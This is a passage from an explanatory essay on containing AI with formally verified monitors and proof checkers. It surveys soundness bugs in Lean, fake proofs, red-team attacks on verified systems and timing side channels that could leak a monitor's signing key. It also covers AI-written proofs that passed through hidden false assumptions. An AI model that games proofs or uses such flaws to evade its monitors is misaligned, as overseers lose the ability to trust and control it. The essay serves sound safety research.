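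An axiom audit finds many of these shortcuts. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom, or unproved principle, that a theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to check that the list contains only the three standard ones. *Lean Refactor* (2026) applies the same check to AI-written proofs for VERINA and confirms that the code and the theorem haven't changed.

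Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what an extra axiom can do. Anthropic had announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and the security company produced a fake one that took a few lines. It used `native_decide`, a command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. For one string function, the compiled code disagreed with Lean's own definition:

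```
by Lean's definition:     the slice is empty
by the compiled code:     the slice is the whole string
therefore:                the empty string = a non-empty string
```

Lean accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem derived from a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The proof's axiom list included an axiom from `native_decide` in addition to Lean's three standard ones. Lean's kernel had worked properly, but the extra axiom meant that the proof also relied on the compiler being correct.

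An audit doesn't find assumptions written into the theorem, because "if A, then the program is safe" can be proved without any extra axiom even if A is false. At one stage, the xv6 theorem about recovering from power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, so it proved nothing about recovery. The agent had recorded this assumption in a long list of details in a design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read to the end. They learned of it when they asked the agent whether all its projects were finished. The agents' design notes run to 165,505 lines, so reading all of them wasn't realistic. The final theorem does cover files that survive a reboot.

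### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in Lean's kernel that could make it accept a proof of any statement. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where they could already cheat in simpler ways. People who used comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs, were safe.

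The second bug was worse. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean team's account. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug also worked against comparator.

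The usual remedy is to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel. One such kernel, nanoda, didn't have the second bug, but it had one of its own, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. If two checkers each wrongly accept one honest mistake in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same mistake about one time in a million. A second checker also forces an attacker to find another bug, but it adds no protection once the attacker knows a bug in each checker and can exploit both in one proof.

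Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. The behaviour that Philipp, Rinard and Ye and colleagues observed is reason enough to check AI-written proofs as if they were attempts to mislead, whatever the AI intended.

### What people still have to read

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check. The xv6 project gives an idea of how much they would have to read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich traced every definition that affects the meaning of their console theorem and counted 4,627 lines, less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote. Those lines describe the memory, the devices, the initial disk and the permitted output. The theorem also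 depends on 21,212 lines generated from the official model of the RISC-V processor.

People can't tell by reading alone whether the model matches real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran 77 tests on an emulator, a real processor and a third implementation, and found 35 differences from their model. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and then had to update the proofs for the disk driver.

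## How have verified systems held up under attack and testing?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for errors in their own model of the hardware. Other people have been attacking and testing verified software for more than a decade, often with access to the source code. Some failed to break it, and others published long lists of bugs.

### A red team inside a drone

In the 2010s DARPA ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether formal methods could keep attackers out of military vehicles. Fisher, who managed the programme, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter, and that Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

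A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft at the start and again as the work went on. The testers had the design documents, source code, compiled programs and analysis results. They reported the flaws they found, and the engineers fixed them in the next version.

At the start, the red team could take over the aircraft remotely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an attack on a quadcopter running conventional software. The attackers got in through a flaw in the video camera's software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the link to the ground, and flew the quadcopter to their own base. Nothing prevented the camera's software from changing the keys, even though it had no need to.

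The engineers' main remedy was to separate the parts. DARPA (2025) reports that they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines with formal methods and divided up the code on its mission computer. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports that by August 2015 a board running seL4 handled the quadcopter's communication and encryption. The board also ran an untrusted copy of Linux in a virtual machine for the red team to attack, a setup close to that of an AI agent in a virtual machine.

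At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the Little Bird helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The attack failed, and DARPA says the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone that ran seL4, and Heiser writes that nobody compromised it.

Anderson put little faith in a penetration team's failure to break in. HACMS is better evidence than a single failure, because a red team had succeeded against the original software. But by the final attack, the engineers had rewritten most of the quadcopter's code, separated its parts and repaired what the red team reported. Nobody attacked an aircraft with the same separation but no proofs, so we can't tell how much the proofs contributed. The account of the final flight also comes from the programme's sponsor. And separation protects only against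 effects outside the permitted channels, so a hijacked camera could still send false pictures to the ground.

### Random programs for compilers

A fairer comparison comes from compilers, because one can give the same tests to verified and unverified ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years doing this with a tool called Csmith:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables.
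2. Several compilers translate the program, at various optimisation settings.
3. The testers run every version. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler made a mistake.

Testers don't need to know a program's correct output in advance, but the program must have only one correct output. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading outside an array, and compilers may handle these in any way. Much of the work in Csmith therefore went into generating programs that avoid undefined operations and still use most of the language.

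Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Testing also found bugs in CompCert, the C compiler whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning, but its bugs were in unusual places. Six wrong-code bugs were in the front end, the unverified part that read the C program and worked out the types of its expressions. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a number in 16 bits, but the model set no limit on that number's size. CompCert could therefore produce code that was correct for the modelled processor but rejected by the real assembler.

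Csmith found bugs in the optimising middle stage of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs*, a 2019 blog post, quotes the passage reporting this result. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than larger compilers, which leaves fewer places for bugs and may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

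### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree, for example on the contents of a shared database, even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Such systems are hard to test. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three systems with machine-checked proofs, Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet, and found 16 bugs. Moon and Varshney took the structure of their containment proof from IronFleet.

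| Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash while the server is writing its log leaves half an entry, and the server can't restart |
| The specification | 3 | The specification promises less than users expect |
| The verification tools | 2 | A fault in the tools undermines the result of the verification |
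| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Some of these bugs crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong results. The last row is zero even though Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work, according to a passage of theirs that Faria (2017) quoted in a reply on a system safety mailing list.

Most of the shim bugs occurred because the shim failed to guarantee something the proof relied on. A proof about a distributed system starts from assumptions such as "the disk keeps what the program wrote" or "the network delivers each packet at most once", and the shim has to make these true on a real machine. Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the network never duplicating packets, but the underlying network protocol can deliver a packet twice, which could cause the database to violate its consistency guarantee.

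Failures in specifications were harder to see. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* warn that a specification may promise too little or too much, and ask whether it requires each request to be carried out at most once. Without that requirement, a system could pay twice when a client repeats a payment request because the first reply was lost.

Because the bugs were concentrated at the edge of the proved code, Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only those parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A framework for AI agents also has a shim, the code that turns the model's text into an action and carries it out. Anyone who deploys a verified framework should probably test that code first.

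### Leaks through time

All of these bugs were in software, and someone could have found them by reading the code carefully. Timing attacks exploit the hardware and work even if the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is many times faster than the main one. Suppose two programs take turns on one processor, and seL4 permits no communication between them. The first program uses a lot of memory if a secret bit is 1 and hardly any if it is 0. Heavy use pushes the second program's data out of the cache, so the second program runs slightly slower on its next turn. By measuring its own speed, the second program can learn the bit, even though neither program has read or written anything that belongs to the other.

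seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover this leak. Like noninterference in general, the theorem compares what an observer sees in two runs, and its model leaves out how long anything takes. Heiser explains that the official description of a processor's instructions omits timing on purpose, so a proof based on that description can't rule out timing leaks. This is Lampson's covert channel from 1973, with a cache in place of a busy disk.

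Speculative execution makes the problem worse. When a processor reaches a branch before it has computed which way to go, it predicts the direction and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed the cache. In January 2018 researchers announced two families of attack based on this, Meltdown and Spectre. Meltdown exploits processors that briefly use data from kernel memory before enforcing the rule that the program may not read it. In Spectre, an attacker influences the predictions so that another program handles its own secrets in a way that leaves traces in the cache. The usual mathematical model of a processor can't represent either attack, because in that model a forbidden read fails and a discarded instruction has no effect.

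The April 2018 release notes for seL4 version 9.0.0 describe defences against Meltdown and Spectre on x86 processors. To defend against Meltdown, the kernel keeps almost all of its memory out of the address space in which ordinary programs run, so a speculative read can reach little of it. The developers of unverified operating systems had to make the same kind of repair, and seL4's proofs gave its developers no advantage in making it.

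These attacks read memory but don't write to it. An AI agent that used one could not change the monitor's code or policy, so the integrity theorem would still hold. But the agent might learn the monitor's signing key. Even a leak of 100 bits per second would reveal a 256-bit key in less than three seconds.

Researchers at UNSW Sydney, where seL4 originated, call their remedy time protection. An operating system already divides memory between programs, and time protection does something similar for the hardware that affects speed:

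- The kernel gives each program its own section of any large cache they share.
- It resets whatever it can't divide, such as the small caches and the record of past branches, each time the processor switches between programs.
- It makes every switch take the same time, because the reset might otherwise take longer after some kinds of activity than after others.

The kernel can do this only if the processor lets it divide or reset every part that one program can influence and another can measure. Many processors don't, and an operating system can't make up for that.

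The gap is still open. Heiser described the work as in progress in March 2026, and the confidentiality proof that Proofcraft completed that August has the same limit. For now, an operator worried about these attacks can run the agent on a separate computer, so it shares no cache or processor with the monitor, and have the monitor reply at fixed times.

### What auditors found around the seL4 proofs

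In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed three security flaws in version 16.0.0 of the kernel. Two of them also affected verified configurations. One was the crash in cache maintenance on ARMv7. In the other, the kernel failed to save a processor register properly when it switched between virtual machines, so one machine could overwrite a value another was about to read. This second flaw had been in the 64-bit Arm version since 9.0.0. Neither flaw contradicts a theorem, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance and switching work correctly.

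The third and most serious flaw affected only unverified x86 configurations. A malicious virtual machine could work with its helper program, which the kernel is supposed to confine, to run arbitrary code inside the kernel.

For the next release, 17.0.0, seL4's developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, including unproven code in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues it fixed. The auditors could skip the code that the proofs cover, which is useful when the rest of the kernel is small enough to read.

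People also found some of the bugs fixed in version 16.0.0 while trying to verify a newer version of the kernel for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks.

### An AI with a fuzzer

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, with a fuzzer. The main theorem about lean-zip covers files smaller than one gigabyte.

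The blogger gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on finding out that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib. This produced two bugs:

- **In the Lean runtime.** The runtime is the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When it reserves memory for an array, it adds a few bytes for bookkeeping to the requested size. If the requested size is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to a small one. The runtime then reserves a tiny space, and the program may write far more data into it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
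- **In lean-zip's archive reader.** This part has no theorems. It believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a small file could make it request more memory than the machine had and crash.

The first bug matters more to anyone building a gate for AI output in Lean, because the gate must be memory-safe and some Lean programs that read files were not.

Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. A fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones, so its runs aren't independent random tests. If they were, this result would put the rate of such errors below about one in 35 million runs, with 95% confidence, but even that wouldn't bound the risk from an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. The result is also partly due to the language, since Lean keeps ordinary programs from reading or writing outside an array even if no one proves theorems about them. The fuzzing checked for crashes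 and memory errors, so it hardly tested the theorem that decompression reverses compression.

### A dispute about verified cryptography

libcrux is a cryptographic library from a company called Cryspen, which has verified many of its core modules. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software began publishing flaws in it and in a related library, hpke-rs. The latest version of his paper, from June, lists 13. According to Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects against future quantum computers. It came from an inconsistency between versions of the code for different processors in the order of bytes within a number. Another could make the library reuse a number that it must use only once.

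The other four were in the specifications and proofs. The specification of ML-KEM, a standard for encryption, had a wrong constant in one place and was missing a step in another, and one proof about it was false. For ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, the specification of multiplication was wrong, which invalidated proofs that took it as an axiom.

Cryspen had replied to the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledging that not all of libcrux was verified and that users had to trust the verification tools and the compilers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that nobody had found bugs in the verified code, and disputes it. Both sides could be right if "verified code" means only the code that runs. But a wrong specification is still a serious problem, because either the code matches it and has the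 same mistake, or the code is right and the proof can't really have connected the two.

Kobeissi isn't a neutral judge, since he and Cryspen have been arguing in public for months. But he also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. He thinks the projects differ mainly in how they manage these failures, for example in whether they document what the proofs cover and rerun the proofs whenever the code changes.

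### More bugs in the proof checker

The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 would have passed most of the usual checks. According to an advisory on Openwall (2026), a mailing-list archive for security researchers, such a proof passed Lean's strictest kernel checking and depended on no axioms, so an axiom audit would have found nothing wrong.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that anyone who reviewed the proof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The post also points out that Kumar used the bug to publicise his company, which relies on Candle, a rival, verified proof checker that he helped write. The post's author is betting that a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

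Lean's release notes list further bugs that could make the kernel accept false statements. A bogus proof that exploited one of them also passed the independent checker nanoda. Kumar had needed a separate bug in each checker, but here a single mistake was enough. Programmers who implement the same theory can misunderstand it in the same way, so the errors of two checkers aren't fully independent.

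Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have this bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to prove such a checker correct, and the attempt had already exposed one soundness bug.

AI also found a flaw in how Lean runs programs. Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method when it found the faulty string function that its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

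### Bugs that only a proof found

Proofs have exposed some of the bugs that fuzzers miss. Anthropic and a verification company called Theorem had Claude convert the existing fuzz tests of 123 open-source libraries into specifications. Claude then tried to prove that 239 entry points to these libraries could not crash under stated conditions. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, the work produced about 180 million lines of proof, checked by Rocq, and uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs.

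One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer would almost never have tried such a file, because it keeps inputs small to complete millions of runs. The proofs apply only to compiled RISC-V code for single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. The figures come from Anthropic, and nobody independent appears to have checked how many of the bugs matter in practice.

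### Where the flaws lay

| Where the flaw lay | Cases |
|---|---|
| Running code covered by a proof | None |
| Specifications and proofs | Three bugs in the distributed systems; four in libcrux |
| Model of the processor | Two bugs in CompCert |
| Unverified code beside the proved code | Six bugs in CompCert's front end; 11 in the distributed systems; nine in libcrux and hpke-rs; lean-zip's archive reader; seL4's cache maintenance, register switching and x86 virtual machines |
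| Compiler or runtime | Lean's memory allocation; Lean's string function |
| Proof checkers and other verification tools | Two bugs in the distributed systems; several in Lean's kernel; at least two in nanoda |
| Hardware | Meltdown, Spectre and other timing leaks |
| No flaw found | The final HACMS attack; the DEF CON challenge |

The first row would be empty no matter how often verified systems failed, so it isn't evidence that failures are rare. If a theorem is true and its assumptions hold, the program can't violate it. Any failure must therefore come from an assumption, the specification or a tool.

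The CompCert result doesn't have this weakness, because Yang and colleagues counted every wrongly compiled program, whatever the cause, and still found no errors in the optimiser. The eight-month study of the distributed protocols is good evidence for a similar reason. Fonseca and colleagues looked for any misbehaviour, so they could have found some in the proved parts even where the specifications permitted it.

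The table can't provide a failure rate. Bugs in software that its makers call verified are surprising, so people publish them, but few people write up audits that find no bugs. The entries are also too different to count together, ranging from a crash in an archive reader to an attack that affects most of the world's processors. None of these studies involved months of attacks by an attacker as capable as the strongest current AI models. The closest was the 19-hour fuzzing run, which took only one weekend to find a flaw in the runtime that every Lean program uses.

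## Do undecidability theorems rule out containment by proof?

Researchers have cited theorems in support of two nearly opposite claims about containment by proof, but neither claim follows from the theorems. Some argue that containment by proof faces an obstacle that engineers can't remove, unlike most bugs in a shim or a proof checker, because no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Others have claimed that every safe system has a proof of its safety.

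### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953 to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

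For containment, the relevant property is "emits the forbidden output X". Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect checker for it. Then for any program T and input I, we can write this program and give it to the checker:

```
program Q:
    run T on input I, and discard anything it prints
    emit X
```

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever emit a given output X. For any program T and input I, we can write a program Q that runs T on I and emits X if and only if T halts. A checker that could decide whether Q emits X could therefore decide whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

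Suppose T searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is the claim that no such number exists. To decide whether Q is safe, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, "and allows it otherwise". The strategy relies on a function Harm(R, D), which returns true if running R on D would harm humans and false if it wouldn't.

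They prove that no algorithm can compute Harm for every R and D. The proof uses a program like Q that runs an arbitrary computation and then calls `HarmHumans()`, a routine that harms people.

This theorem is about arbitrary programs, while a superintelligence would be one particular program. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can run any program it finds in its input, and that its language includes `HarmHumans()` as an explicit operation. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented the result in those terms.

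CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers study particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports this reply. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer, and a busy beaver is one that writes as many symbols before halting as any machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every number of states, and they noted that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a proof checked by Coq.

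But CSER's reply doesn't fully answer the argument. If one fixed program can run whatever its input describes, predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting every program. CSER responds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That may be possible, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new scripts. A better reply is that containment doesn't require predicting what the AI will do.

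### Refusing and stopping

A checker can err by accepting a program that emits X or by refusing one that never would. Rice's theorem implies that no checker that always gives an answer can avoid both errors on every program. But a checker can easily avoid accepting unsafe programs, for instance by refusing everything. A proof checker does better, because it accepts programs that come with valid proofs that they never emit X and refuses the rest.

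Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, we have to live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They don't consider that all of these errors could be refusals of harmless programs. Their definition of containment rules this out by requiring a strategy to allow every harmless run. Most people who worry about a dangerous AI would gladly accept containment that sometimes blocks harmless programs.

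A monitor that can stop a program, like Schneider's, doesn't need to judge it in advance at all:

```
program monitored(P):
    run P
    whenever P tries to emit something:
        if it is X:    stop P
        otherwise:     release it
```

monitored(P) never emits X, whatever P is. If P is the program Q, the monitor lets T run without a time limit and stops Q if Q reaches its last line, so nobody has to know beforehand whether T halts. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because a checker can accept programs whose text has this form, and the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text.

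The monitor works even on the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. They assume that `HarmHumans()` is an explicit operation, so a monitor could block it. Real harm is harder to block because it isn't a single named operation, and an agent might cause it with an ordinary email. Specifying harm would remain a problem even if the halting problem could be solved.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But engineers need to verify the monitor rather than the superintelligence, and they can restrict the monitor as much as they like. The seL4 proofs, for example, place no restriction on the programs that the kernel runs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more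 broadly that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, though he accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be verified.

### What the refusals cost

However good a checker is, there is always a safe program that it has to refuse. A programmer can write one that contains its own text and does the opposite of what the checker expects:

```
program C:
    ask the checker whether it accepts C
    if it accepts C:    emit X
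    otherwise:          stop
```

If the checker accepted C, C would emit X, and the checker would have accepted an unsafe program. A checker that never makes this mistake must therefore reject C or never return an answer. In either case C emits nothing, so C is safe.

Losing C does no harm, because nobody needs it. A more realistic loss is a useful program that is safe for a reason nobody can yet prove. Suppose an AI writes software for a prize fund that pays 1,000 dollars to whoever submits a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and no program may pay out more than 100 dollars without approval. If the conjecture is true, the software never pays anybody, so it obeys the rule. But the checker has to refuse it until somebody proves the conjecture.

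As in the packet-filter example, the AI can fix this by adding a check, in this case a line that requests approval before any payment over 100 dollars. The proof is then easy and doesn't depend on Goldbach's conjecture. This doesn't work when the program has no safe way to stop or wait, as in an aircraft's flight controls.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) raised practical objections to relying on proofs. Steve Omohundro, who had proposed such proofs with Max Tegmark, defended the idea in the debate that followed. He wrote that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that "actually holds for a system" has a formal proof. If he were right, a checker would refuse a safe program only when nobody had found the proof yet.

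A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. Gödel proved in his completeness theorem that if a statement is true in every model of the axioms, then the axioms prove it. But the usual axioms of arithmetic have more models than people intend. Besides 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, some models contain extra "numbers" that are larger than all the ordinary ones.

This matters because a proof about a program is partly a proof about numbered steps. A real computer reaches only ordinary steps, such as step 5 or step 5 billion. A program might never emit X at an ordinary step but, in one of the strange models, emit it at an extra step that no computer can reach. "The program never emits X" is then true of every actual run but false in that model, so the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that the statement has a proof.

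Here is a program like that. F stands for a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

```
program S:
    for every finite string s, shortest first:
        if s is a valid proof in F that 0 = 1:
            emit X
```

If F is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradictions, S searches forever and emits nothing, so S is safe. But a proof in F that S is safe would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a consistent F can't prove that S is safe.

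S isn't entirely far-fetched. If it had checked the proofs with Lean's kernel as it was before the fixes of July 2026, it would have emitted X, given enough time and memory, because that kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction.

A weaker version of Omohundro's claim is true. If a program emits X on some run, a record of that run proves that it does. If S stopped after a billion strings, a record of the whole search would prove S safe. Omohundro recommends giving a hard search a time limit and a safe way to fail.

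He also points out that people can add an unproved belief to their axioms. With "F is consistent" as an extra axiom, S is easy to prove safe. But the proof is only as reliable as the new axiom, and the enlarged system has its own version of S.

Omohundro has a better argument that doesn't need the completeness theorem. He says programmers who are confident in their code have some argument in mind for why it works. If that argument is correct, a formal version should be only about 4 to 10 times as long. If programmers have no such argument, they shouldn't deploy the code where it could hurt people. This is a reason to design systems whose safety is simple to explain, and the safety of the monitor above can be explained in one sentence.

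### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Two recent papers present new impossibility results about AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI can't have all three qualities in the title. Everything depends on how they define them:

- **Safe** means that the system never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted** means that people assume the system is safe.
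- **Artificial general intelligence** means that whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), the conference version of the paper, keeps the main result but replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new names are better, because a system that makes no false claims can be "safe" in the original sense even if it deletes all your files.

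The proof resembles the argument about C. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always halt:

```
program G:
    if A answers "G always halts":    loop forever
    otherwise:                        stop
```

If A gave that answer, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives it, so G halts. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that G halts, but A can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan use a longer program to cover an A that behaves randomly or sometimes fails to reply.

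They prove similar results about planning, about finding routes through a network, and about whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Requiring only roughly correct probabilities doesn't help either. Even if A's stated probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.25, there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which A always abstains.

The result doesn't show that people reason better than machines. The human proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate, and A could reach the same conclusion by saying "G halts if I am accurate". The same construction works on people. If G asks a mathematician called Alice instead of A, and Alice is always accurate, she can't say that G halts, although a colleague who trusts her can. Panigrahy and Sharan state that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that their results concern the worst case.

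The theorem doesn't affect a fixed monitor around an AI, because no single system needs all three qualities. The monitor has to be accurate and trusted, but it can be far too simple to solve problems that people solve. The AI behind it can be arbitrarily capable and doesn't have to be trusted. The theorem does apply to the answers that get through. A trusted box that releases only claims with proofs can't answer some questions that people can. The theorem also applies when one AI judges whether another AI's programs are safe.

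### A system that keeps changing

An AI that rewrites itself seems harder to contain, since a proof about the old program may not apply to the new one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that nobody can certify such a system persistently unless it eventually stops changing what it computes.

He represents self-modification as an update rule Φ, an algorithm that turns each program into its successor. P is the property that people want to preserve. The theorem makes three assumptions:

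- What the successor computes depends only on what the original program computed, not on how its text was written.
- At least one program has P before the update and lacks it afterwards.
- A program that never returns any answer lacks P, and so does its successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the update leaves its status unchanged. Keeping the same status after the update is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

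The third assumption excludes the rules that matter most for containment, because a program that never answers complies with "never emit X". This gap is easy to fix, since Rice's theorem requires only one program whose status the update preserves and one whose status it changes.

A more serious problem is the step from this theorem to the conclusion about persistent certification. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about one system and all its successors. Suppose P is "answers every question with a positive number", and the update replaces each answer v with 2v − 5. This satisfies all three assumptions. For example, a program that always answers 1 has P, but its successor always answers −3. Now start with a program that always answers 6:

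```
6 → 7 → 9 → 13 → 21 → ...
```

Whenever v is above 5, 2v − 5 is larger than v, so the answers keep growing and stay positive. This proves by induction that the system will always have P, although it never stops changing.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if people allow only updates that can't break P, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. A fixed monitor sacrifices less, because the AI can still rewrite itself completely and only its outputs have to obey the policy. Moon and Varshney's containment theorem holds whatever action the AI chooses at each step, so it still holds if the AI rewrites itself between steps.

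He also argues that adding a supervisor doesn't avoid the problem. A supervisor able to verify everything a general AI might do would have to be a general AI itself, and would need its own supervisor. A weaker one could check only a finite set of inputs, so an AI could behave well on those and badly on all the others. This is essentially Dijkstra's argument against relying on tests. But a monitor checks each output when the AI produces it, rather than testing a sample of inputs in advance, so it can still block the result if the AI misbehaves on an untested input.

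The theorem becomes relevant when the AI can also update the monitor. The remedy is to require a proof with every update, though Gumbau Mezquita rightly notes that this blocks some safe changes whose proofs are too long. Updates to the proof checker are a special case, because a system like F can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI therefore couldn't use F to prove that a new checker for F accepts only true statements. But it might prove that a faster checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted, which would make the new checker as trustworthy as the old one.

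## Could verified software contain an AI more capable than its designers?

A proof about a monitor covers every sequence of actions, including actions the monitor's designers never imagined. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to control superhuman AI. It argues that however intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible, such as finding two even numbers with an odd sum.

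They would let AI write programs and proofs, but never the proof checker. One checker they mention, for the proof language Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python.

### Machines that run only proved programs

Their plan goes far beyond a monitor around one AI. Every powerful chip would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance with the chip's specification, and would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories would also need a proof before they could act. Further rules, such as a voting procedure, would control how people could change these requirements.

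Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design software, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past every one of these checks.

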